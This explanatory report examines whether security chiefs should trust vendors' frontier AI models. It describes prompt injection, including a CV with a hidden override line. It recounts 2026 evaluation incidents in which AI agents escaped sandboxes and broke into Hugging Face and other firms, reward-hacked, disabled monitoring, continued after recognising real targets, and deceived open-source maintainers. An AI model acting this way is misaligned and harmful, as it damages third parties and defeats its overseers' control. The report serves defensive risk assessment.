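# Whether chief information security officers should trust third-party frontier AI models, and what evidence would justify it

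## What is a CISO deciding when a vendor's frontier model is approved?

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's data and systems. This includes deciding which outside suppliers may hold that data or connect to those systems, and on what conditions. Those suppliers now include companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Such a model can summarise contracts, write code or sort security alerts, but it has to read the organisation's material to do so. A CISO who approves one lets a system that another company built, and usually runs, read confidential material and sometimes act on it.

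### Who takes the decision

CISOs seldom make this decision alone. A business owner, the manager who wants the tool, argues for approval and should sign for the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. Lawyers negotiate the contract. Privacy staff establish whether personal data may go to the vendor and to its own suppliers, known as subprocessors. Vendors do not always disclose these suppliers, so the check also protects the customer. According to IAPP's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts*, a vendor with an incomplete list of subprocessors can face enforcement under EU data protection law before its customer does, as long as the customer can show that it did proper due diligence.

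The board decides how much risk of this kind the organisation will accept, though many boards have nobody responsible for cyber security. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's official statistics, 31% of businesses and 68% of large ones reported board-level responsibility for it. Firms also don't always follow their security team's advice. A respondent at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm told interviewers that the firm had adopted a new customer database that did not support multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), even though the respondent had raised the problem at the start.

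Half of organisations now have a dedicated AI governance committee where this argument can take place, according to *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) from IANS, a firm that sells research and advice to security teams. In a later survey of 113 CISOs, IANS (2026) and the recruitment firm Artico Search found that 74% of those optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, against 40% of the pessimists. The survey doesn't show whether clear ownership causes the optimism, and a firm that recruits security executives has some interest in finding that leadership matters more than tools. Still, the result fits the pattern in the database story, where the person who wants the product tends to win if nobody has settled who owns the risk.

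### How a company vets an ordinary supplier

The established routine is called third-party risk management. US bank regulators set it out in joint guidance in June 2023, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) lists its five stages as planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination.

When a company buys a payroll service, it first works out what data the service will hold (salaries, bank details) and what harm a failure would cause. It then sends the supplier a questionnaire about encryption, staff access and past breaches, and asks for certificates from an outside auditor confirming that the supplier meets a security standard. Lawyers write the important answers into the contract. The company reviews the supplier about once a year and has a plan for getting its data back when the relationship ends.

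According to National Law Review's summary of the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, critical activities call for more rigorous oversight. An activity may count as "critical" if a supplier's failure could expose the bank to significant risk, or if the activity has a significant impact on customers, finances or operations. The guidance also advises banks to involve compliance, risk and technology staff as well as lawyers. In the passage that InsuranceNewsNet reprinted, directors typically consider whether they receive regular reports, whether supplier relationships fit the bank's risk appetite, and whether managers act when a supplier deteriorates.

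Outside banking, the routine is less consistent. DSIT and the Home Office found that 15% of British businesses, and 48% of large ones, formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers. The share of large businesses that require some standard or accreditation of their suppliers rose from 21% to 41% in a year. One large property firm requires Cyber Essentials Plus, a British government-backed certificate, because trained auditors test the supplier's systems on site, so the result is "not just self-reported".

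### What the approval covers

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads security tickets. Employees forward suspicious emails to a queue, monitoring software adds alerts, and a few analysts work through several hundred tickets a day. The assistant would write a five-line summary of each new ticket and propose a priority before an analyst takes over.

The company could use a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's or a cloud provider's computers, so every ticket is sent outside the company. Or it could use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) it can download and run on its own machines without sending anything out. People confuse the two. A charity in the British survey said it used "closed-source AI" so that its material was "held internally". It may have meant a business account with good privacy terms, but a closed model is normally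 hosted, so the material would normally be sent to someone else's computers.

"Frontier" is a looser term. An American executive order of June 2026 created an official category, the "covered frontier model", for models with advanced cyber capabilities. But the threshold is classified, and TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* warns buyers not to expect vendors to disclose it, so a CISO cannot look up whether a product is covered.

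The ticket assistant becomes an agent once someone connects the model to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. With access to the ticket system, it could set the priority itself, and with access to user account management, it could lock out an employee whose password seems stolen. Its authority is everything it is able to read, change or send, regardless of its instructions. The more authority it has, the more evidence a CISO needs before approving it.

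A CISO should approve a specific configuration, meaning a model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data and surrounding software, because "the model" is too vague. TechTarget suggests that buyers ask vendors, among other things, whether the model can interact with ticketing systems or production environments, and whether it can make changes without meaningful human review. These are good questions, but the vendor can only partly answer them, because the assistant's access to a production system depends on the current permissions set by the customer's own engineers.

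### How a model differs from ordinary software

Programmers write the payroll service's rules, so when it miscalculates a pension contribution, someone can find the faulty line and compare it with the intended rule. A language model ranks tickets using parameters that training adjusted over an enormous body of text. Nobody wrote its ranking rule, and no complete specification exists against which to check each case. Tests cover only a sample of its behaviour, so a thousand well-ranked tickets are decent evidence about the next ordinary ticket but weaker evidence about a strange one. The difference from ordinary software is partly one of degree, because large programs also have bugs that nobody has found in years.

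A sharper difference is that the text a model reads can change what it does. In prompt injection, that text causes the model to follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it is following the candidate's instructions instead of the recruiter's.

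The attack resembles SQL injection, an older attack familiar to security staff, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it never runs the input as a command. David C argues that the comparison misleads people because a language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token, a fragment of a word. Developers can make an attack harder by marking off the untrusted text or training the model to prioritise the real instructions. Filters that look for known phrases help less, because an attacker can rephrase. He thinks the weakness may never go away entirely and that security teams should treat it as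 a residual risk. A successful attacker, he writes, could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow.

The ticket assistant is likely to face this problem because employees fill its queue with emails they find suspicious, so attackers wrote much of what it reads each day. An attacker can simply add a line of white text on a white background to a phishing email, asking automated reviewers to record the message as a routine newsletter.

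The vendor can also change the product. Suppliers of ordinary online software do this all the time, but their release notes can list the new functions and the repaired faults. When a vendor replaces one model version with another, or adjusts the filters around it, the behaviour may shift in thousands of small ways that no release note could enumerate. A yearly review is a poor instrument for catching that. In Help Net Security's *CISOs flag gaps in third-party risk management* (2026), CISOs describe supplier questionnaires as static, and the article adds that periodic reviews often miss what changes between cycles. (The survey behind it is by Panorays, which sells software for monitoring suppliers.)

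### Trust, reliance and five separate claims

An organisation relies on something when it arranges its work to depend on it. Trust is a belief that the thing will behave as claimed, held firmly enough that the organisation stops checking. An organisation can rely on something without trusting it in this sense, as a shop relies on its cashiers but still counts the tills every evening.

The ticket assistant can fall anywhere between the two. If analysts open every ticket and use the proposed priority only to choose their order, a bad ranking causes some delay. Suppose that after three quiet months they stop opening the tickets marked "low". The configuration is still the one the CISO approved, but the company now trusts the assistant to recognise an intrusion, and nobody decided that it should. An approval therefore has to state what people will do with the output as well as name the software.

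The question "Do we trust the vendor?" is no better, because it combines at least five claims that can be true or false independently. IANS, for instance, uses "trust relationships with vendors" to mean one of them, the willingness to expose sensitive information to vendors.

| Claim | How it could fail for the ticket assistant | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor protects our data | The vendor stores the tickets longer than agreed, or trains a later model on them | Contract terms on storage and training, and audits of whether the vendor keeps to them |
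| The vendor itself is secure | An intruder at the vendor copies the tickets | Certificates, outside security audits, the vendor's record of breaches |
| The model does what it is asked and stays within scope | The assistant ranks a live intrusion as routine, or an agent version locks an account that it had no instruction to lock | Evaluations by the vendor and by outsiders, and tests on the customer's own tickets |
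| It withstands hostile input | A phishing email lowers its own priority | Attacks that testers mount on the exact configuration |
| It will remain available and unchanged | A new version ranks tickets differently, or the vendor withdraws the old one | Notice periods, a right to stay on a named version, repeated tests, a working alternative |

Evidence for one claim provides little support for the others. Even if a vendor encrypts everything, passes every audit and fully honours its contract, its model may still follow an instruction hidden in a phishing email. The 2026 incidents, in which laboratories' own models reached outside systems, bear most directly on the claim about scope.

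Running an open-weight model shows the same independence. The tickets stay on the company's machines, so the company has to protect them itself. It still has to be sure that nobody tampered with the model file it downloaded, but after that the file changes only if the company changes it. The claims about scope and hostile input are unchanged, and the company now has to gather all the evidence for them without a vendor to ask.

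If David C is right, no current language model fully satisfies the claim about hostile input, so a CISO who demanded proof of it would approve no models. A CISO can know roughly how often attacks succeed and how much damage a successful one would do, and the customer largely controls the damage. For example, an attacker who compromises an assistant that can only write summaries can do no more than produce a misleading one. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

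### How organisations decide at present

The broadest recent figures on whether organisations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them are in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), written with the consultancy Accenture. The share of respondents reporting a process for this rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 2026 figure comprises 40% whose organisations review their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assess them once. About a third have no process. The 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included executives, public-sector security leaders, academics and members of civil society, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. Because these respondents work in or close to security, the share of all companies with such a process is probably lower.

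It is hard to say how much lower. Among British businesses that use AI, are adopting it or are considering it, DSIT and the Home Office found that 24% had practices in place to manage its security risks, 38% planned them within a year and 31% had no plans. The sample represents all businesses, most of them tiny, and some of that group were not yet using AI. The two figures measure different things in different populations, so the gap between them doesn't mean they disagree.

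Neither figure covers what a process contains. Most of the available numbers on that come from Panorays (2026), which surveyed 200 CISOs at US-based companies and, again, sells the remedy. Its chief executive, in Techzine's *Why AI adoption requires a dedicated approach to cyber governance*, reports that 52% put AI vendors through the same general onboarding as any other supplier and that only 22% have adapted their onboarding for them. The 22% is hard to interpret because its description varies: it is the share with adapted onboarding in the Techzine article, with a "dedicated, documented policy" on Panorays's own site, and with "formal vetting processes" in the press release. A company could easily have one of these without the others. The 52% is described more consistently, but it is less damning than Panorays makes it sound. General onboarding was built to establish whether a supplier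 protects data and keeps intruders out, and it does that about as well for an AI vendor as for a payroll service, but it was never designed to find out how a model behaves.

Many models also enter a company without approval, inside products it already buys. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that only 38% of organisations track how their third parties use or govern AI. Ncontracts, another seller of supplier-management software, surveyed 173 people in financial services, and 72% said they were only partially aware of which vendors use AI, according to MBA NewsLink's *Ncontracts* article. Vendors' surveys should be treated with caution, but these figures are worrying unless they are greatly exaggerated.

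*AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026), a survey of 113 CISOs, gives the most detail on what happens after an AI tool is approved. Among respondents, 66% have a stand-alone AI policy and 60% keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audit or recertify their inventory. At least three in five of those registers are therefore not reviewed on a schedule, even though vendors keep changing the products listed. Of the CISOs surveyed, 71% have never tested their AI systems by attacking them, and 37% say such testing is not currently a priority. External data, which is where injected instructions come from, enters 74% of the AI environments, but only 19% of the organisations have any means of detecting or defending against those instructions.

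## What happened when frontier models reached systems they were not meant to touch?

The laboratories that build frontier models test them much harder than most customers do, and in 2026 several of those tests reached other organisations' systems. Cyber evaluations measure what a model could do for a real attacker by asking an agent to break into practice computers. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment kept apart from the testers' other systems. To see the model's full ability, testers often switch off the vendor's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in the commercial product, which leaves the sandbox to protect everyone else.

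### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find a security flaw in software and show that it can exploit the flaw. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

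OpenAI's staff believed that these agents could not reach the internet. The agents could fetch software packages only through an internal service that stood between them and the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they used a previously unknown flaw in that service to get online from 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke in by combining flaws in its systems with login credentials that its users had left exposed online. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories.

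The agents also took production credentials and some private data, and one of them copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. They drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached production. Along the way, they used an account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, and a program run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

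Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI likewise thought the agents were only trying to solve the evaluation. The agent's intent made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which still had an intruder in its production systems and credentials to replace.

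### Anthropic's models in three organisations

In response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar incidents. It found six runs, involving three outside organisations, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each run, the model was given a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, and believed this to be true, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

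In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm of the three incidents. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased test model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

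The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in its written reasoning but carried on. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. The test model stopped once it had worked out that its target was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but says that three uncontrolled cases are too few to be confident.

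Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found that six, or about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in at a real organisation. That rate is low, but it excludes any failed attempts.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its staff did not expect the agents to approach real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, with seven models, in which an agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

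In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities to press for approval of the change, but a human maintainer spotted the code and refused. One agent also publicly offered to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

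Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI's figures imply that it went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are unreliable because most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and the later runs were not independent of it. They are not directly comparable with Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 either, because AISI also counted failed attempts.

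### Cases with less detail

Meta has found that its AI systems broke into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the models read only public information and compromised nothing, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into government sites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

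California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If true, the Australian case would be more serious than the American one. But this is one party's claim in a lawsuit, so it deserves less weight than laboratories' reports of their own failures.

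### Faults of the model and faults of the environment

The better-documented incidents all combined a mistake in the set-up with questionable behaviour by the model.

| Incident | What the environment contributed | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | A shared service with a route to the internet, and tasks that may have had no solution | Attacks on systems outside the task, in search of answers |
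| Opus 4.7 at a real company | A live connection that the prompt denied, and a fictional name that matched a real one | It continued after identifying the company as real |
| Mythos 5's public package | The same unnoticed connection | It reasoned its way out of a correct suspicion |
| AISI's agents and the open-source project | Open internet access, no instruction to avoid deceiving people, and some faulty task prompts | Deception of real people, which it had no instruction to attempt |

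Anthropic argues that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend. This argument is convincing for the first contact with each company, because the prompt was false and a good exercise contains realistic-looking targets. It is much less convincing for what Opus 4.7 did after identifying the company as real, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

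AISI's incident also counts against a purely operational explanation. Its agents were allowed to use the internet, so a false statement about internet access can't explain why Mythos 5 behaved badly there too. Some of AISI's prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve it legitimately. AISI still can't say how far the agent believed that the people it was deceiving were fictional.

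OpenAI places more of the blame on its models. It calls the behaviour misaligned and traces it partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions and so made them more likely to do it again. Developers call this reward hacking. Difficult tasks made the behaviour worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Less persistent agents might have given up on these tasks, and agents would have had less reason to look for a way out if the tasks had been solvable.

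If the fault is in the access a model was given, the customer's engineers can fix it the same day by closing a connection or removing a permission. If the fault is in a hosted model itself, only the vendor can retrain it, and the customer has no direct way to confirm that the retraining worked.

### How far the incidents bear on a paying customer

Customers have good reasons not to infer too much from these incidents. The testers had asked for hacking, which nobody asks of a ticket assistant. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, and some agents were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's products permit. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did.

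When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold up, they are a strong argument against expecting the same behavior in commercial products. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and it ran them itself, after the event, on its own products. A company that builds its own ticket assistant on OpenAI's model writes its own instructions and connects its own tools, so it may get only part of that reduction.

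At least one of the incidents involved a released model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's production workers and copied private data into a public dataset. Customers buy the same underlying model, though not in the configuration those agents used.

Two episodes from OpenAI's training runs weaken the argument that models hack only when given a hacking task. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, but the material it needed was behind links it could not open. It tried and failed to break through the package service to reach them. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no control for setting it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time that way. Both were routine office tasks with something missing, and such tasks are common. The ticket assistant would face one whenever somebody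 asked it to attach a login record that its account can't open. Since these agents were still in training and lacked the commercial safeguards, the episodes don't prove that a finished product would do the same, but they make it harder to rule out.

OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

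The strongest reason for customers to take the incidents seriously is that experts made the mistakes, and most companies will configure their agents with less expertise and less time. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over the package service. The responders took the service offline, blocked the vulnerable routes they had identified, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet through a different flaw. Anthropic and Irregular, which both specialise in this work, wrongly believed that a connection was closed.

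AISI's position is the closest to a customer's. It knew exactly what access it had granted but misjudged what a capable model would do with it. Customers also grant live access deliberately, because an agent can't handle tickets without access to the ticket system.

The incidents also bear on the vendor's own security. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model took administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's environment and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected, and Anthropic says its evaluations run on infrastructure with no access to customer data. Still, customers of a hosted model now have to consider that one of the vendor's own models could breach the vendor's systems. This applies even to an assistant that only summarizes tickets, because the vendor still receives them.

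Refusing to buy a frontier model wouldn't have protected anyone in these incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of the company's name, and Mythos 5's package ran on whatever systems downloaded it. A CISO who approves no AI still has to defend against agents that other people run.

### Hostile input in a deployed assistant

None of these incidents required an attacker. The best-known case of hostile input in a commercial assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using the company's emails and documents. The researchers showed that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and that when the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed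 the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

The objections to transfer don't apply to EchoLeak, because Copilot was a finished product doing ordinary work with its normal safeguards on. EchoLeak is a better guide than the Hugging Face incident to what might go wrong with an assistant that can only read and summarise tickets, since outsiders already write much of what that assistant reads. The 2026 incidents matter more as the assistant is given more authority.

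AISI found that one agent had planted instructions where it reasoned that other automated AI systems might find and follow them. Hostile text in the ticket queue could therefore come from somebody else's misbehaving agent as well as from a criminal.

### The legal aftermath

American authorities have responded faster than usual. On 3 August, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. An unnamed source cited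 by Engadget said the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing and privacy material. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC wants to know whether the companies' public claims matched their practice. Keith noted that when the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled its customers and the public about how safely it tested them. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants the court to order an end to the conduct, make the defendants surrender any profits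 from it, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. No court had ruled on the allegations when the case was filed.

The most widely repeated allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than the company has disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could presumably be anything from a failed attempt to open a blocked file to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the number alone doesn't show how many were serious.

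OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had, among other things, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

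The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about it. The dispute over disclosure is the part of the complaint most relevant to a CISO. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If a court agrees, customers will have reason to doubt that OpenAI would answer a supplier questionnaire, which has no legal force, more fully.

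## Should the model be trusted, or only the system around it?

Security specialists disagree about what to do with a model that outsiders can trick and that sometimes goes beyond its task. Some would assume that it will misbehave and build limits around it. Others would have outside auditors establish whether its developer deserves trust. Some warn that refusing AI has drawbacks of its own, while others would still refuse certain products until they improve. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, recommended refusal in December 2025 and limits in October 2026, and the two recommendations are compatible.

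### Putting the limits outside the model

The case for limits draws on an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. A phisher can't lock an employee's account, but if the ticket assistant can, the phisher only has to trick the assistant into doing it. Engineers can repair a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair language models, so he calls them "inherently confusable". He therefore wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, code that applies a fixed rule without consulting a model.

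Suppose the ticket assistant proposes locking an account. The model has no access to the account system, but a small program does. Before it acts, the program checks that locking is a permitted action, that the login system has separately recorded suspicious activity on that account, and that the assistant hasn't already locked another account in the past hour. If any check fails, the request goes to an analyst. The program runs the same checks even if a phishing email has changed what the model proposes.

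For deciding how tight the limits should be, David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company has no right to lock accounts, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't have that right either.

Gartner gives similar advice, according to IT-Online's *Top five actions CISOs should be taking now* (2026). Gartner considers the model's safety less important than securing the infrastructure and understanding how models interact with the software around them. It tells CISOs to treat every frontier AI deployment as an insider risk, like an employee whose legitimate access could cause harm, and to govern agents by what they are allowed to do rather than by how intelligent the model is.

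The great advantage of this approach is that the customer doesn't need to know why a model might fail. If the assistant can't delete files, a phishing email, a bad update or its own persistence can't cause it to delete them. The customer can also check the permission without the vendor's help.

But the claim that "the assistant can't delete files" also has to be tested. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their test agents couldn't reach the internet. Many companies haven't yet made such a claim. In a Gartner survey of 297 cybersecurity leaders, which IT-Online also reports, 54% said their organisations had no defined approach to limiting agents' access or relied on access rules written for people. Those rules suit agents poorly because an employee's account often opens far more than the job requires, and the company relies on the employee's judgement and fear of dismissal to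 prevent misuse. An agent with the same account gets the same access without those restraints.

The OpenAI case also suggests that Gartner is wrong to play down the model's intelligence. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw that a weaker model would probably have missed, so a barrier that contains one model may not contain its successor. This matters a great deal for an agent that can run code, but little for an assistant that can only return text. Gartner also recommends "guardian agents", which are AI agents that supervise other agents. These may help as an extra layer, but a guardian that reads the same hostile email can be manipulated by it too, so it is not the kind of safeguard David C has in mind.

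Tight limits also make the product less useful. Nearly every ticket contains text from an outsider, so under a strict reading of the privilege rule the assistant could do almost nothing. It couldn't even set a ticket's priority, because the sender of a phishing email has no right to set it. The company might compromise by letting the assistant raise priorities but never lower them. That would stop an attacker from directly lowering an alert's priority, although he could still flood the queue with false emergencies.

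Some failures happen within the limits, such as when an analyst believes a wrong summary. The customer's limits also don't bind the vendor, which still receives the tickets and can withdraw the model. The customer can remove names and passwords before sending a ticket, but a ticket without any sensitive detail would often be too vague to rank. A company that claims to trust only the system around a hosted model therefore still trusts the vendor to protect its data and keep the service running.

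### Earning trust through outside audits

Customers can't inspect a vendor's training process or interview its staff, but an auditor might. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to confidential information, and judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Audits would include the two subjects that matter most to a CISO: unintended behaviour by the model and the security of the developer's information, including user data.

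Their main argument is that publishing more information isn't enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. A developer's own assurances aren't enough either, since companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". Financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains all receive more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does, and companies in many industries already show auditors confidential material under strict terms.

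Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The 2026 incidents, which came after their paper, strongly support this. A review of only OpenAI's commercial products would have missed the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The weakness of the proposal is that such audits barely exist, so a CISO could not yet rely on them alone. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model or its surrounding software changes, so they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer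 hold.

Even an excellent audit of the developer wouldn't reveal that one customer's engineer had given the ticket assistant an administrator's password.

Several people who wrote the proposal have some stake in its success because they work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations would gain work if audits became normal. The paper calls for mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships and for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. This stake is a reason to look hard at how much audits would cost and achieve, but it doesn't undermine the point that customers can't see what happens inside a vendor.

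A related view is that models should earn trust by performing under attack. Computer Weekly's *Why frontier AI must be stress-tested before CISOs trust it* argues that organisations need evidence that these systems work safely in realistic hostile conditions, and that skilled people should supervise them and override them when necessary. The writer's firm worked with AISI to test models on a simulated industrial control system, so he too is recommending something close to his own business. Those tests found that the models still had limitations in complex settings. This is useful to know before giving a model security work, but a model that struggles to attack industrial systems may still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email.

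Sravish Sridhar, chief executive of the compliance software company TrustCloud, also says in SC Media that yearly audits are too slow for AI, and he recommends testing controls continuously.

### What refusal costs

A CISO who rejects an AI tool doesn't stop employees from using AI. The most quoted evidence comes from Verizon, an American telecommunications company that publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. This seems to misdescribe the study, which says that 45% of employees are regular AI users on corporate devices, "authorized or not", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The 45% therefore includes people using the tool their employer bought for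 them.

More worryingly, the study also found that 67% of users reach AI services on their work devices through non-corporate accounts. If that share holds among the regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly use AI at work through an account their employer doesn't control. The employer's terms on storage and training don't cover those accounts, and its security team can't see or delete what they contain. Employees submitted source code to outside AI services more often than any other material. Akamai (2026), which sells security services, likewise reports that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security.

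Two companies that sell controls on AI use argue against bans, and both would profit if CISOs agreed. Kiteworks thinks Verizon's data support governed access to AI instead of a ban. The chief executive of LayerX Security (2026), Or Eshed, says that telling staff not to adopt AI browsers will fail because "productivity always wins". The companies are probably right that a ban with no alternative will push many people towards personal accounts, but the 67% figure doesn't show how many of those people already had an approved tool and ignored it. If most of them did, buying another one would achieve little.

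The other drawback of refusal is that attackers use AI whether or not defenders do. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches now begin with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, the most common way in. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, according to Verizon's press release, AI helped cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

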